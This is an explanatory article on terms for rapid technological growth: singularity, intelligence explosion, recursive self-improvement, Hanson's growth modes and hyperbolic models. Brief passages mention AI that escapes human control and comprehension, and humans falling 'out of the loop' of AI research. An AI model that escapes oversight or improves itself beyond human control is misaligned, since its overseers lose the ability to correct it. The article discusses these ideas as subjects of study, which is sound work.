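# Precise terms for rapid technological growth: intelligence explosion, growth modes and doubling times

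## What singularity has meant, and how growth is measured

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence, advances so fast that human life changes beyond recognition or prediction. The idea dates from the 1950s, and mathematicians, novelists and technology executives have since given it several meanings, some of which contradict one another. Most researchers who study the prospect now prefer narrower terms. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, which dramatically accelerates progress. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate. A takeoff is the transition from AI of modest power to AI of overwhelming power. Most of these terms rely on the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth.

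### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). In a single sentence, Ulam paraphrased a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The sentence doesn't mention machine intelligence or give a date. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance because its value goes to infinity. An essential singularity is a kind where the function comes near every possible value arbitrarily close to that point. Ulam didn't indicate whether von Neumann meant the term in this technical sense.

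Both came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, Vinge dates his first printed use of the word to a column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He argued in the column that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history becomes as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the passage at length. Vinge was thinking of novelists, who can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future if they take such intelligences seriously.

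Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. It describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence would bring it about, and Vinge saw four routes to such intelligence: individual computers, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also noted that von Neumann seemed to have meant ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge would not call that a singularity, because without superhuman minds the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

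Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He uses it for a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and people largely merge with their technology. He dates future advances by extrapolating the exponential growth of technology's powers, and predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The word was later used more loosely. According to Transpolitica, at Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008, it essentially means the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film.

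### Three schools, three claims

By 2007, the meanings of "singularity" had diverged widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that people underestimate future technological change. They expect roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but change accelerates because each advance speeds up later ones. The school's stronger claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

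Yudkowsky named the event horizon school after the boundary around a black hole from which light cannot escape, and placed Vinge in it. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a technology that improves on those brains will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. You would have to be at least as intelligent to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

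The intelligence explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. It holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence leads to further technology. In the strong version, this process behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rises rapidly until it meets physical limits. If each improvement triggered only half of another on average, a first improvement would lead to only one more in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ...), and the process would die out.

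Any one of these strong claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose computing gets cheaper along a smooth curve for a century and forecasters date each new invention correctly, but no machine ever surpasses human intelligence. Then only the accelerating change school was right. Suppose instead that after decades of erratic progress, engineers produce a single superhuman mind whose actions nobody can foresee, but it finds the next improvement too hard to make. Then only the claim about unpredictability was right. Finally, suppose AI research stalls for thirty years, until one system crosses a threshold and improves itself enormously within months, in pursuit of a goal that its makers know well. That would be an intelligence explosion that nobody could have predicted from a trend line, but its broad outcome might be quite predictable, just as a spectator who can't name Deep Blue's next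 move can still bet on it to win.

The chess example points to a weakness in the strong event horizon claim, which treats being unable to predict the details as being unable to predict anything. Transpolitica makes unforeseeable outcomes part of its own definition, but it also offers a comparison that separates the two. If a bomb is wired to a random radioactive trigger, anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen.

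Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim by predicting what lies beyond the horizon. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would no longer keep to the pace that human engineers had set. Yudkowsky called a discussion that mashes the schools together "Singularity paste".

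An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, also defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition came with no argument and that nothing followed from it. He also complained that newspaper readers had invented their own meaning, in which the singularity is a religion for computer enthusiasts.

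### Why analysts dropped the word

The most influential statement against the term, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) in *Superintelligence*, includes both complaints. Bostrom wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many disparate senses, and that the word had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings had no bearing on the book's argument, so he proposed using "more precise terminology" for clarity. The only singularity-related idea he kept was that of an intelligence explosion, which might produce machine superintelligence. He also separated this idea from Kurzweil's style of argument, writing that the case for taking it seriously need not rest on fitting curves to past economic growth.

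The religious overtones of "singularity" appear in the field's own writing. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found an apocalyptic theology prevailing in popular science books on robotics and AI, even though their authors almost uniformly reject the God of Judaism and Christianity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) remarked that futurists apply "singularity" to various pivotal moments, often with an "almost mystical undertone". Ord uses the word only in its mathematical sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which Yudkowsky wrote, dropped the word from its name, having formerly been the Singularity Institute for AI (Goertzel 2015).

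Ambiguity is much the better of the two reasons. An idea can attract believers with religious habits of mind and still be correct, but when a word has several senses, people can mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another. For example, a steady fall in the price of computing supports the accelerating change school but is very little evidence about whether each improvement in AI will set off more than one further improvement. The online glossary AISafety.info lists the senses that writers have stressed (the rate of acceleration, the feedback loop, the unknowability of superhuman minds) and describes the term as "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", meaning researchers who try to make AI systems act as people intend.

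Outside that community the word remains popular. Kurzweil called his 2024 sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Transpolitica defends the word with a four-part definition. It describes a radical break in history that is set off by AIs more intelligent than humans, takes a decade at most, and has an outcome people can't foresee. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, illustrated the trouble with the word in 2026 by using it inconsistently. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that on another podcast, released on 6 December, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity".

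In a little over four months, Altman went from placing the singularity in the present to placing it in the future. He may have changed his mind about the technology or simply used the word differently. Nobody can tell which, because, as Sanders points out, the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold. The two news reports also define it differently. ABC News explained it as the point at which AI can improve itself, which is close to the intelligence explosion school. Sanders describes it as a turning point after which AI escapes human control and comprehension, which is closer to the event horizon school. A reader of both articles could easily think they were about the same event.

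### Level, growth rate and doubling time

More precise talk about fast growth starts from three numbers. The level is how much of something there is: the world's yearly output in dollars, say, or the computing power of all AI chips. The growth rate, *g*, is the proportional increase per unit of time. The doubling time follows from the growth rate. After *n* years of steady growth the level has multiplied by (1 + *g*)ⁿ; setting this equal to 2 and solving for *n* gives

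doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 3% a year, the calculation is 0.693 / 0.0296, or 23.4 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Level after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.34 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

A common shortcut for estimating doubling time is to divide 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. It works well at 3%, where it gives 23.3 years, but at 100% it gives 0.7 years when the right answer is one, because it treats growth as continuous. When growth is continuous, with the level proportional to e^(*kt*), the doubling time is exactly ln 2 / *k*, so a continuous rate of 100% a year doubles the level in 0.69 years. Forecasts of very fast growth often mix annual and continuous rates, and the gap between them widens as growth speeds up. Doubling times avoid this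 confusion and are easier to grasp when growth is fast. For example, "doubles every month" is clearer than the equivalent "grows by 409,500% a year".

The formula also gives the growth rate and doubling time when total growth over a period is known. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous fifty years, the world would be 4.8 times richer by 2050 and about 34 times richer by 2100. Output would multiply by about 7.1 in the fifty years between those dates, which corresponds to growth of roughly 4% a year and a doubling about every 18 years.

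After a single fast year, an observer can't tell a one-time jump in the level of output from a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose AI doubles the world's output in one year and growth then returns to 3%. The world stays about twice as rich as it would otherwise have been, but the next doubling again takes about 23 years. If growth instead stayed at 100% a year, output would be about a thousand times larger after a decade.

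### Three shapes of growth

The clearest way to distinguish kinds of growth is to compare their successive doubling times. In exponential growth these are constant, so if the first doubling takes eight years, every later one does too.

An exponential curve therefore has no special point. On an ordinary graph, the place where it seems to bend sharply upwards depends on the scale, and extending the graph to a later year moves the bend later too. Exponential growth alone doesn't give a date for a singularity, so the date has to come from a threshold that someone chooses. The popular date of 2045, for instance, comes from an argument that Transpolitica describes and criticises, in which a computer costing about $1,000 would by then match all human brains combined.

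In super-exponential growth the doubling times keep shrinking, with no floor beneath them. (If they shrank from eight years towards a floor of four and stayed there, growth would settle into an ordinary exponential.) Hyperbolic growth is the dramatic case, in which the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. Let each doubling take half as long as the one before:

8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 16 years

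The sum never exceeds 16, no matter how many terms one adds, and each term represents another doubling. The level therefore passes every finite value before year 16.

| Level (start = 1) | Exponential: every doubling takes 8 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 8 | year 8 |
| 4 | year 16 | year 12 |
| 8 | year 24 | year 14 |
| 16 | year 32 | year 15 |
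| 1,024 | year 80 | year 15.98 |

Both paths first double after eight years, and someone who had watched only those years might have trouble telling them apart. The hyperbolic path follows the formula 16 / (16 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. The formula divides by zero at *t* = 16, which makes that point a mathematical singularity. This is the only sense of the word with an exact definition, which is a finite time at which the quantity in a model goes to infinity.

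A quantity follows such a path when its level feeds back strongly enough into its own growth. Ord writes the standard model as an equation in which the yearly increase of a quantity *A* is proportional to *A* raised to some power. With a power of 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly increase, so the proportional growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. With a power of 2, doubling *A* quadruples the yearly increase, and each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the table. Any power above 1 eventually leads to a singularity. With a power of 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so if the first doubling takes eight years, the singularity is a little over 27 years away, compared with 16 for a power of 2. Other equations allow growth that accelerates for ever without reaching infinity at any date.

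Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that growth will become infinite. On the hyperbolic path above, the fourteenth doubling would take less than nine hours, and no factory, power grid or laboratory expands that fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; modellers generally assume that some limit takes over first and the curve flattens. Physicists similarly treat singularities as signs of where a model must break down. A hyperbola could still be the best description of the few years before the limit, which might contain most of the growth, but it can't describe what happens on the date when it becomes infinite.

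Anyone who offers a replacement for "singularity" should therefore say what quantity grows, since chips, AI capabilities and world output may grow at very different speeds. They should say how fast it grows, preferably as a doubling time, and whether that doubling time is shrinking. A forecast also needs a mechanism, because we can't tell when a trend will stop if we don't know what causes it. And it needs a date, or at least a range like Vinge's 2005 to 2030, so that others can check whether it was wrong.

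## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, first described the mechanism behind the term "intelligence explosion" in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). Good argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Machines would then take over every problem in science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The version that most people now quote is from a later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

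### The argument and its gaps

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often stop there, but Vinge includes the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

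The premises establish only one generation of better machines. An explosion needs many, and Good left that step implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are, and therefore better at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

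Good argued that progress in AI would speed up because the research produces systems that can themselves do research. A falling price curve for computing gives no such reason for the fall to speed up. By Good's definition, even a very steep rise in AI systems' abilities isn't an intelligence explosion if they contribute nothing to the design of their successors.

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires three things of such a hypothesis: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Good named the quantity, intelligence, but didn't say how to measure it, so his term has no unit. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and grants that a critic might deny this. IQ doesn't help much, since it ranks people against one another, and a score of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence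 of a score of 100. Ord points out that some recent models avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently AI uses computing power, so strictly speaking they describe a "labour explosion".

Good's intelligence explosion has no specified rate either. Chalmers separates it from a speed explosion, an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. In a speed explosion, artificial researchers of human ability become faster but need not become more intelligent. They double the speed of computer processors in two years and then run on the faster processors, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on.

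Chalmers then combines the two. If each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, each step takes half as long as the last, as in the hyperbolic example. All the steps then fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. If processor speed stays fixed, intelligence grows by 10% every two years and doubles about every 14.5 years. Both cases produce a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, so Good's argument is compatible with either. It also doesn't establish how long the process lasts or where it stops.

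### Why better designers might not be enough

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument about three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision prevents it. Chalmers was deliberately cautious about timing, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

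The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. It depends on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of this assumption. Suppose human intelligence is 100, a designer's ability is measured by the intelligence of the best machine it can build, and people can build a machine of 110. This machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, so under the thesis it is also a 10% better designer and can build a machine of 121. The next machine reaches 133, and the forty-ninth in the series is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a human.

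If a gain in intelligence instead improves design ability by only half as much in percentage terms, the machine of 110 is a 5% better designer than people are and builds a machine of 115.5. That machine is a 2.5% better designer than its predecessor and builds one of about 118.4. The sequence keeps rising but never reaches 122. There is no explosion, even though every machine is more intelligent than its designer and designs a better machine in turn, as Good argued.

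| Gain over the previous machine | 10th machine | 50th machine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 259 | 11,739 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2%, ... | 133 | 156 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... | 121 | 121 | just over 121 |

In the middle row the gains shrink more slowly. Intelligence grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to reach twice the human level. Improvement can therefore continue forever without causing an explosion if the gains keep shrinking. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, people can disagree about whether the gains are shrinking. If we measure progress by the share of exam questions a machine gets right, measured progress has to slow as the score nears 100%, even if the machine is still becoming more useful as a researcher.

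Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 contributions to a symposium on the paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on the thesis.

A more familiar objection is that no sequence of better machines can go on forever, because energy is finite and signals can't travel faster than light. Chalmers accepts this, but replies that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines could go far beyond us before reaching any. This answers the claim that the existence of a limit rules out an explosion, but it doesn't show that machines would improve quickly. In the last row of the table, progress stalls at 121 even without a physical limit.

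In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to turn Good's idea into a question that evidence could settle by asking about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can invest some of its cognitive work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then do more cognitive work. The outcome depends on how much each round of investment yields, just as a business that reinvests its profits may take off or stagnate depending on what the next dollar earns.

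In a paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down its return-on-investment curve and say which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. The abstract in MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) lists some of the history that people cite: the evolution of early humans and their relatives, Moore's law, and the improvement of chess programs. The proposal is an advance on Good. Ideas can get harder to find even as smarter researchers find them faster, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Economists have since tried to estimate this.

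The engineers behind Moore's law grew in number and had better tools each decade, but their brains stayed about the same. Their record is therefore much weaker evidence about what extra intelligence would achieve than about what extra engineers and equipment can achieve.

### Recursive self-improvement

Many writers treat "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, as another name for the intelligence explosion. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's writing in the 2000s about a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Its literal meaning is weaker than "explosion", because recursive self-improvement can taper off, as it does in the bottom row of the table, where every machine improves on its designer.

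Ord defines RSI very inclusively for this reason. The term covers AI that does almost none of the research on its successor as well as AI that does all of it, whether the system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch. Its abilities may grow explosively, progress may only speed up by some multiple, or the gains may quickly run out. Ord's examples of partial automation include AI that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. On this definition RSI began years ago, and whether it will become explosive is a separate question. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took a similar view in a July note (METR, 2026). They had helped to model RSI to learn whether to expect progress in AI capabilities to accelerate.

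Other definitions are much more demanding. Cunningham's collection includes one from the AI company Anthropic, where Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved the term in June 2026 for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet", they wrote. That same month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to speed up in a compounding way. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes a different distinction. In "easy" recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI researchers replace human AI developers and build other, better systems. In "hard" RSI, a system redesigns itself while keeping the same memories and goals.

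These differences mattered more as the phrase spread. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. In September the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), subtitled "a skeptic's take on Recursive Self-Improvement". Naam uses the two terms interchangeably in the title and subtitle, but someone could doubt the explosion and still accept that AI helps to improve AI.

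The argument intensified in November 2026, after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. On the forum LessWrong, invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, argued that a crude form of recursive self-improvement was already happening. Anthropic was still using the phrase for something in the future. A passage about its research methods, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted that month, predicts further acceleration "as we approach recursive self-improvement". Both statements could be true, because invertedpassion was writing about AI helping with research and Anthropic about AI doing it alone.

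Some of the disagreement was factual. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that recent gains came largely from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and that progress on those doesn't guarantee progress on the other tasks that AI research requires. As evidence, Salvaggio cited an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI models the questions behind unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The scientists then graded the models' attempts. The models coped with the engineering but made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed.

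This is decent evidence that those models couldn't yet run a research programme alone. It is much weaker evidence against the prosaic version, because a laboratory can speed up a great deal if people choose the hypotheses and AI does the engineering. It also doesn't test Good's argument, which concerns machines that far surpass people at every intellectual activity, including choosing hypotheses.

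Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had used the phrase in February for the automation of AI research. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball wrote that the leading American laboratories had already begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering, and that this automation would speed up during the year. Ball later wrote a post on the terminology of recursive self-improvement (RSI), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed on 18 November along with several other pieces.

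Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has no precise starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has "clearly begun in earnest". By then, humans are increasingly out of the loop, progress is speeding up, and we should expect this to continue through what would once have been many years' worth of progress. Observers can check the first two conditions at the time, at least roughly. The third is a forecast, so two people who agree about everything that has happened so far can still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

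The choice of definition matters if governments regulate RSI. Ord mentions legal restrictions as a possible response to its dangers, and Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell RSI apart from routine AI development. A ban on RSI in Ord's sense would cover any AI company whose programmers use an AI coding assistant, while a ban using Favaro and Clark's definition would have covered nobody in June 2026, by their own account.

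## Robin Hanson's growth modes and the hyperbolic alternative

Whereas Good reasoned about a hypothetical machine, other writers have studied how often the growth rate of the whole economy has changed in the past. They use estimates of world output from prehistory to the present, though much of this data is guesswork. The economist Robin Hanson interprets the estimates as a few very long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by rare jumps in the growth rate. The alternative interpretation is that growth has been speeding up all along, following a hyperbola with some irregularities. People have used both interpretations to forecast drastic acceleration this century.

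### Three modes in two million years

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until 2000) models gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Nobody measured this before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. This is possible because for most of history people lived close to subsistence, and extra output led to population growth. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points.

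Hanson first tried a sum of exponentials, in which a fast-growing term can be too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake the rest. A sum of four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But one of the terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to match to anything in economic history. It seemed to be needed only because a plain sum makes every transition between terms sharp, while the change from farming to industry was gradual.

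So Hanson turned to a formula that economists use for combining inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

combined output = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the old mode's output and *y* is the new one's. With *a* = 1 this is the ordinary sum. A large *a* makes the total nearly equal to the larger output, so the switch is sudden, while an *a* close to zero spreads the switch over a long time. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. The difference makes sense historically, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry. With this formula three modes were enough, and the average error was 1.7%.

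| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 doublings of brain size |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 doublings (about 480-fold) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 doublings (about 190-fold) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | 9.2 doublings by 2000 (about 590-fold) |

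The top row shows the size of the largest animal brains rather than economic output. Hanson included it as a reference because a human economy couldn't begin until an animal had a human-sized brain. In the other rows, each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before it.

The 6.3 years in the bottom row is an estimate of the doubling time industry is heading toward. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he thought it was in the middle of a slow transition.

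### From 6.3 years to 16 days

The doubling time fell from 909 years under farming to 6.3 years under industry, which made growth 909 / 6.3 = 144 times faster. If a new mode is 144 times faster than industry, its doubling time is 6.3 / 144 = 0.044 years, which is 16 days, or 2.3 weeks. Using the speed-up from hunting to farming instead gives about nine days, and using the one from brains to hunting gives about 15 days. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

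The next mode's starting date is much less certain. If industry produced only as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the industrial term's doublings, starting when it becomes the largest term, gives 2067 or 2075. Using brains as the model gives 2072 by one count and 2120 by the other. Hanson also checked what the method would have predicted from data ending in 1900. The CES model gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. It therefore predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the method is worse at predicting dates than growth rates.

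His stated range for the new doubling time changed a good deal between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave it as "between one month and four years". By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) had it "measured in weeks, not years", and in the abstract of his later version it was "days, not years". Most of the change probably came from the choice of formula. The sum of four exponentials gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The 1-year and 4-year values arise only because the odd 58-year term splits the jump from farming to industry into two smaller jumps, of about 15 and 4 times. The CES formula removes that term and also cuts industry's doubling time from 15 years to 6.3. In *Re*, the notice of a further revision in April, Hanson (2000) also mentions new figures for prehistoric population, but those don't affect the step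 from farming to industry.

In 2004 Hanson estimated a doubling time of seven to sixteen days for the next growth mode in a popular essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) forwarded to the Extropians' mailing list. The essay adds the expansion of the universe as an even earlier mode, about 300 times slower than the growth of brains. Six years divided by 300 is about seven days, so the fast end of the range seems to come from comparing the growth of animal brains with the growth of the distance between galaxies. It is hard to see why that ratio should be relevant to an economy.

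A more serious problem is that the 6.3-year doubling time enters the calculation twice, as the starting point and in the speed-up, so any error in it is squared. With the observed doubling time of 15 years, industry is only about 61 times faster than farming, and the next doubling time is three months. We can also now test the estimate. In the CES formula, growth at the moment when two modes are equal is the average of their rates, which gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years for 2020. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the latest doubling of gross world product took from 2000 to 2019, so the economy was not approaching the six-year doubling time that a forecast of weeks assumes.

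Even three months would be extraordinary, and Hanson accepted that such a forecast needs an explanation of how it could happen. In the 2004 essay, he looked for one in labour. About 70% of the world's income pays for human work, and the supply of workers is limited because the human population grows slowly. Machines that could do almost everything people do would remove this limit, because factories could build as many as were needed. Hanson thought that scanning human brains and simulating them on computers was a likelier route to such machines than writing intelligent software. Finney wondered how this fitted with another essay, in which Hanson had concluded that one new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth.

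The essay also describes how such a transition might look if it were as gradual as the transition to industry. Growth is 6% in 2040, and the change in 2041 is no bigger than a normal fluctuation. Growth then rises to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. It passes 30% a year, which economists often use as the threshold for explosive growth, by 2044, only two years after the first clear sign.

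### A date for infinity

The hyperbolic reading began with a paper on population, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster published in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), they fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve goes to infinity on the date in their title, and each doubling takes half of the time left before that date. In 1960 there were 66 years left, so the population should have doubled in about 33. By 2016 a doubling should have taken about five years, and by the end of 2025 about half a year.

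The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't expect population to follow the curve to its end. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points to the original paper's discussion section, which suggests that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population.

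The date has now passed, and the prediction fails even allowing for its margin of error. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when the formula predicted about 14%. Total population still stayed close to the curve until the 1990s, according to Shendruk, because a fall in the growth rate takes decades to noticeably affect the total.

Population growth slowed because women had fewer children as the world got richer, not because of hunger. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives United Nations figures showing an average of about five children per woman in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2015–20. This matters for the economic version of the hyperbolic model, which relies on extra output leading to extra people.

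### Why growth might feed on itself

The economist Michael Kremer set out that version in 1993. Suppose that each person has the same small chance of hitting on a useful idea and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has it. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Suppose also that people are close to subsistence, so that better technology soon means more people and not richer ones. Population then grows in step with technology, and we get

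growth rate of population = *c* × population

where *c* is a constant. This is Ord's equation with a power of 2, and it gives von Foerster's hyperbola. Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years, and the results came out close to this, with the growth rate rising roughly in proportion to population.

Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added chance. Written informally, the model is

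growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

where *y* is gross world product, *s* reflects how much output people reinvest and how productively, and *δ* is the slow decay of what they have built. The important number is *B*, which is Ord's power minus 1, so growth is exponential if *B* is zero and can reach infinity if it is above zero. Kremer's hyperbola has a *B* of 1. Roodman's preferred estimate was 0.55, with which each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

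The random shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and their effects carry forward. A bad century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly. Roodman ran the model ten thousand times from 10,000 BC, and actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is right, and nobody could be anywhere near that sure of it.

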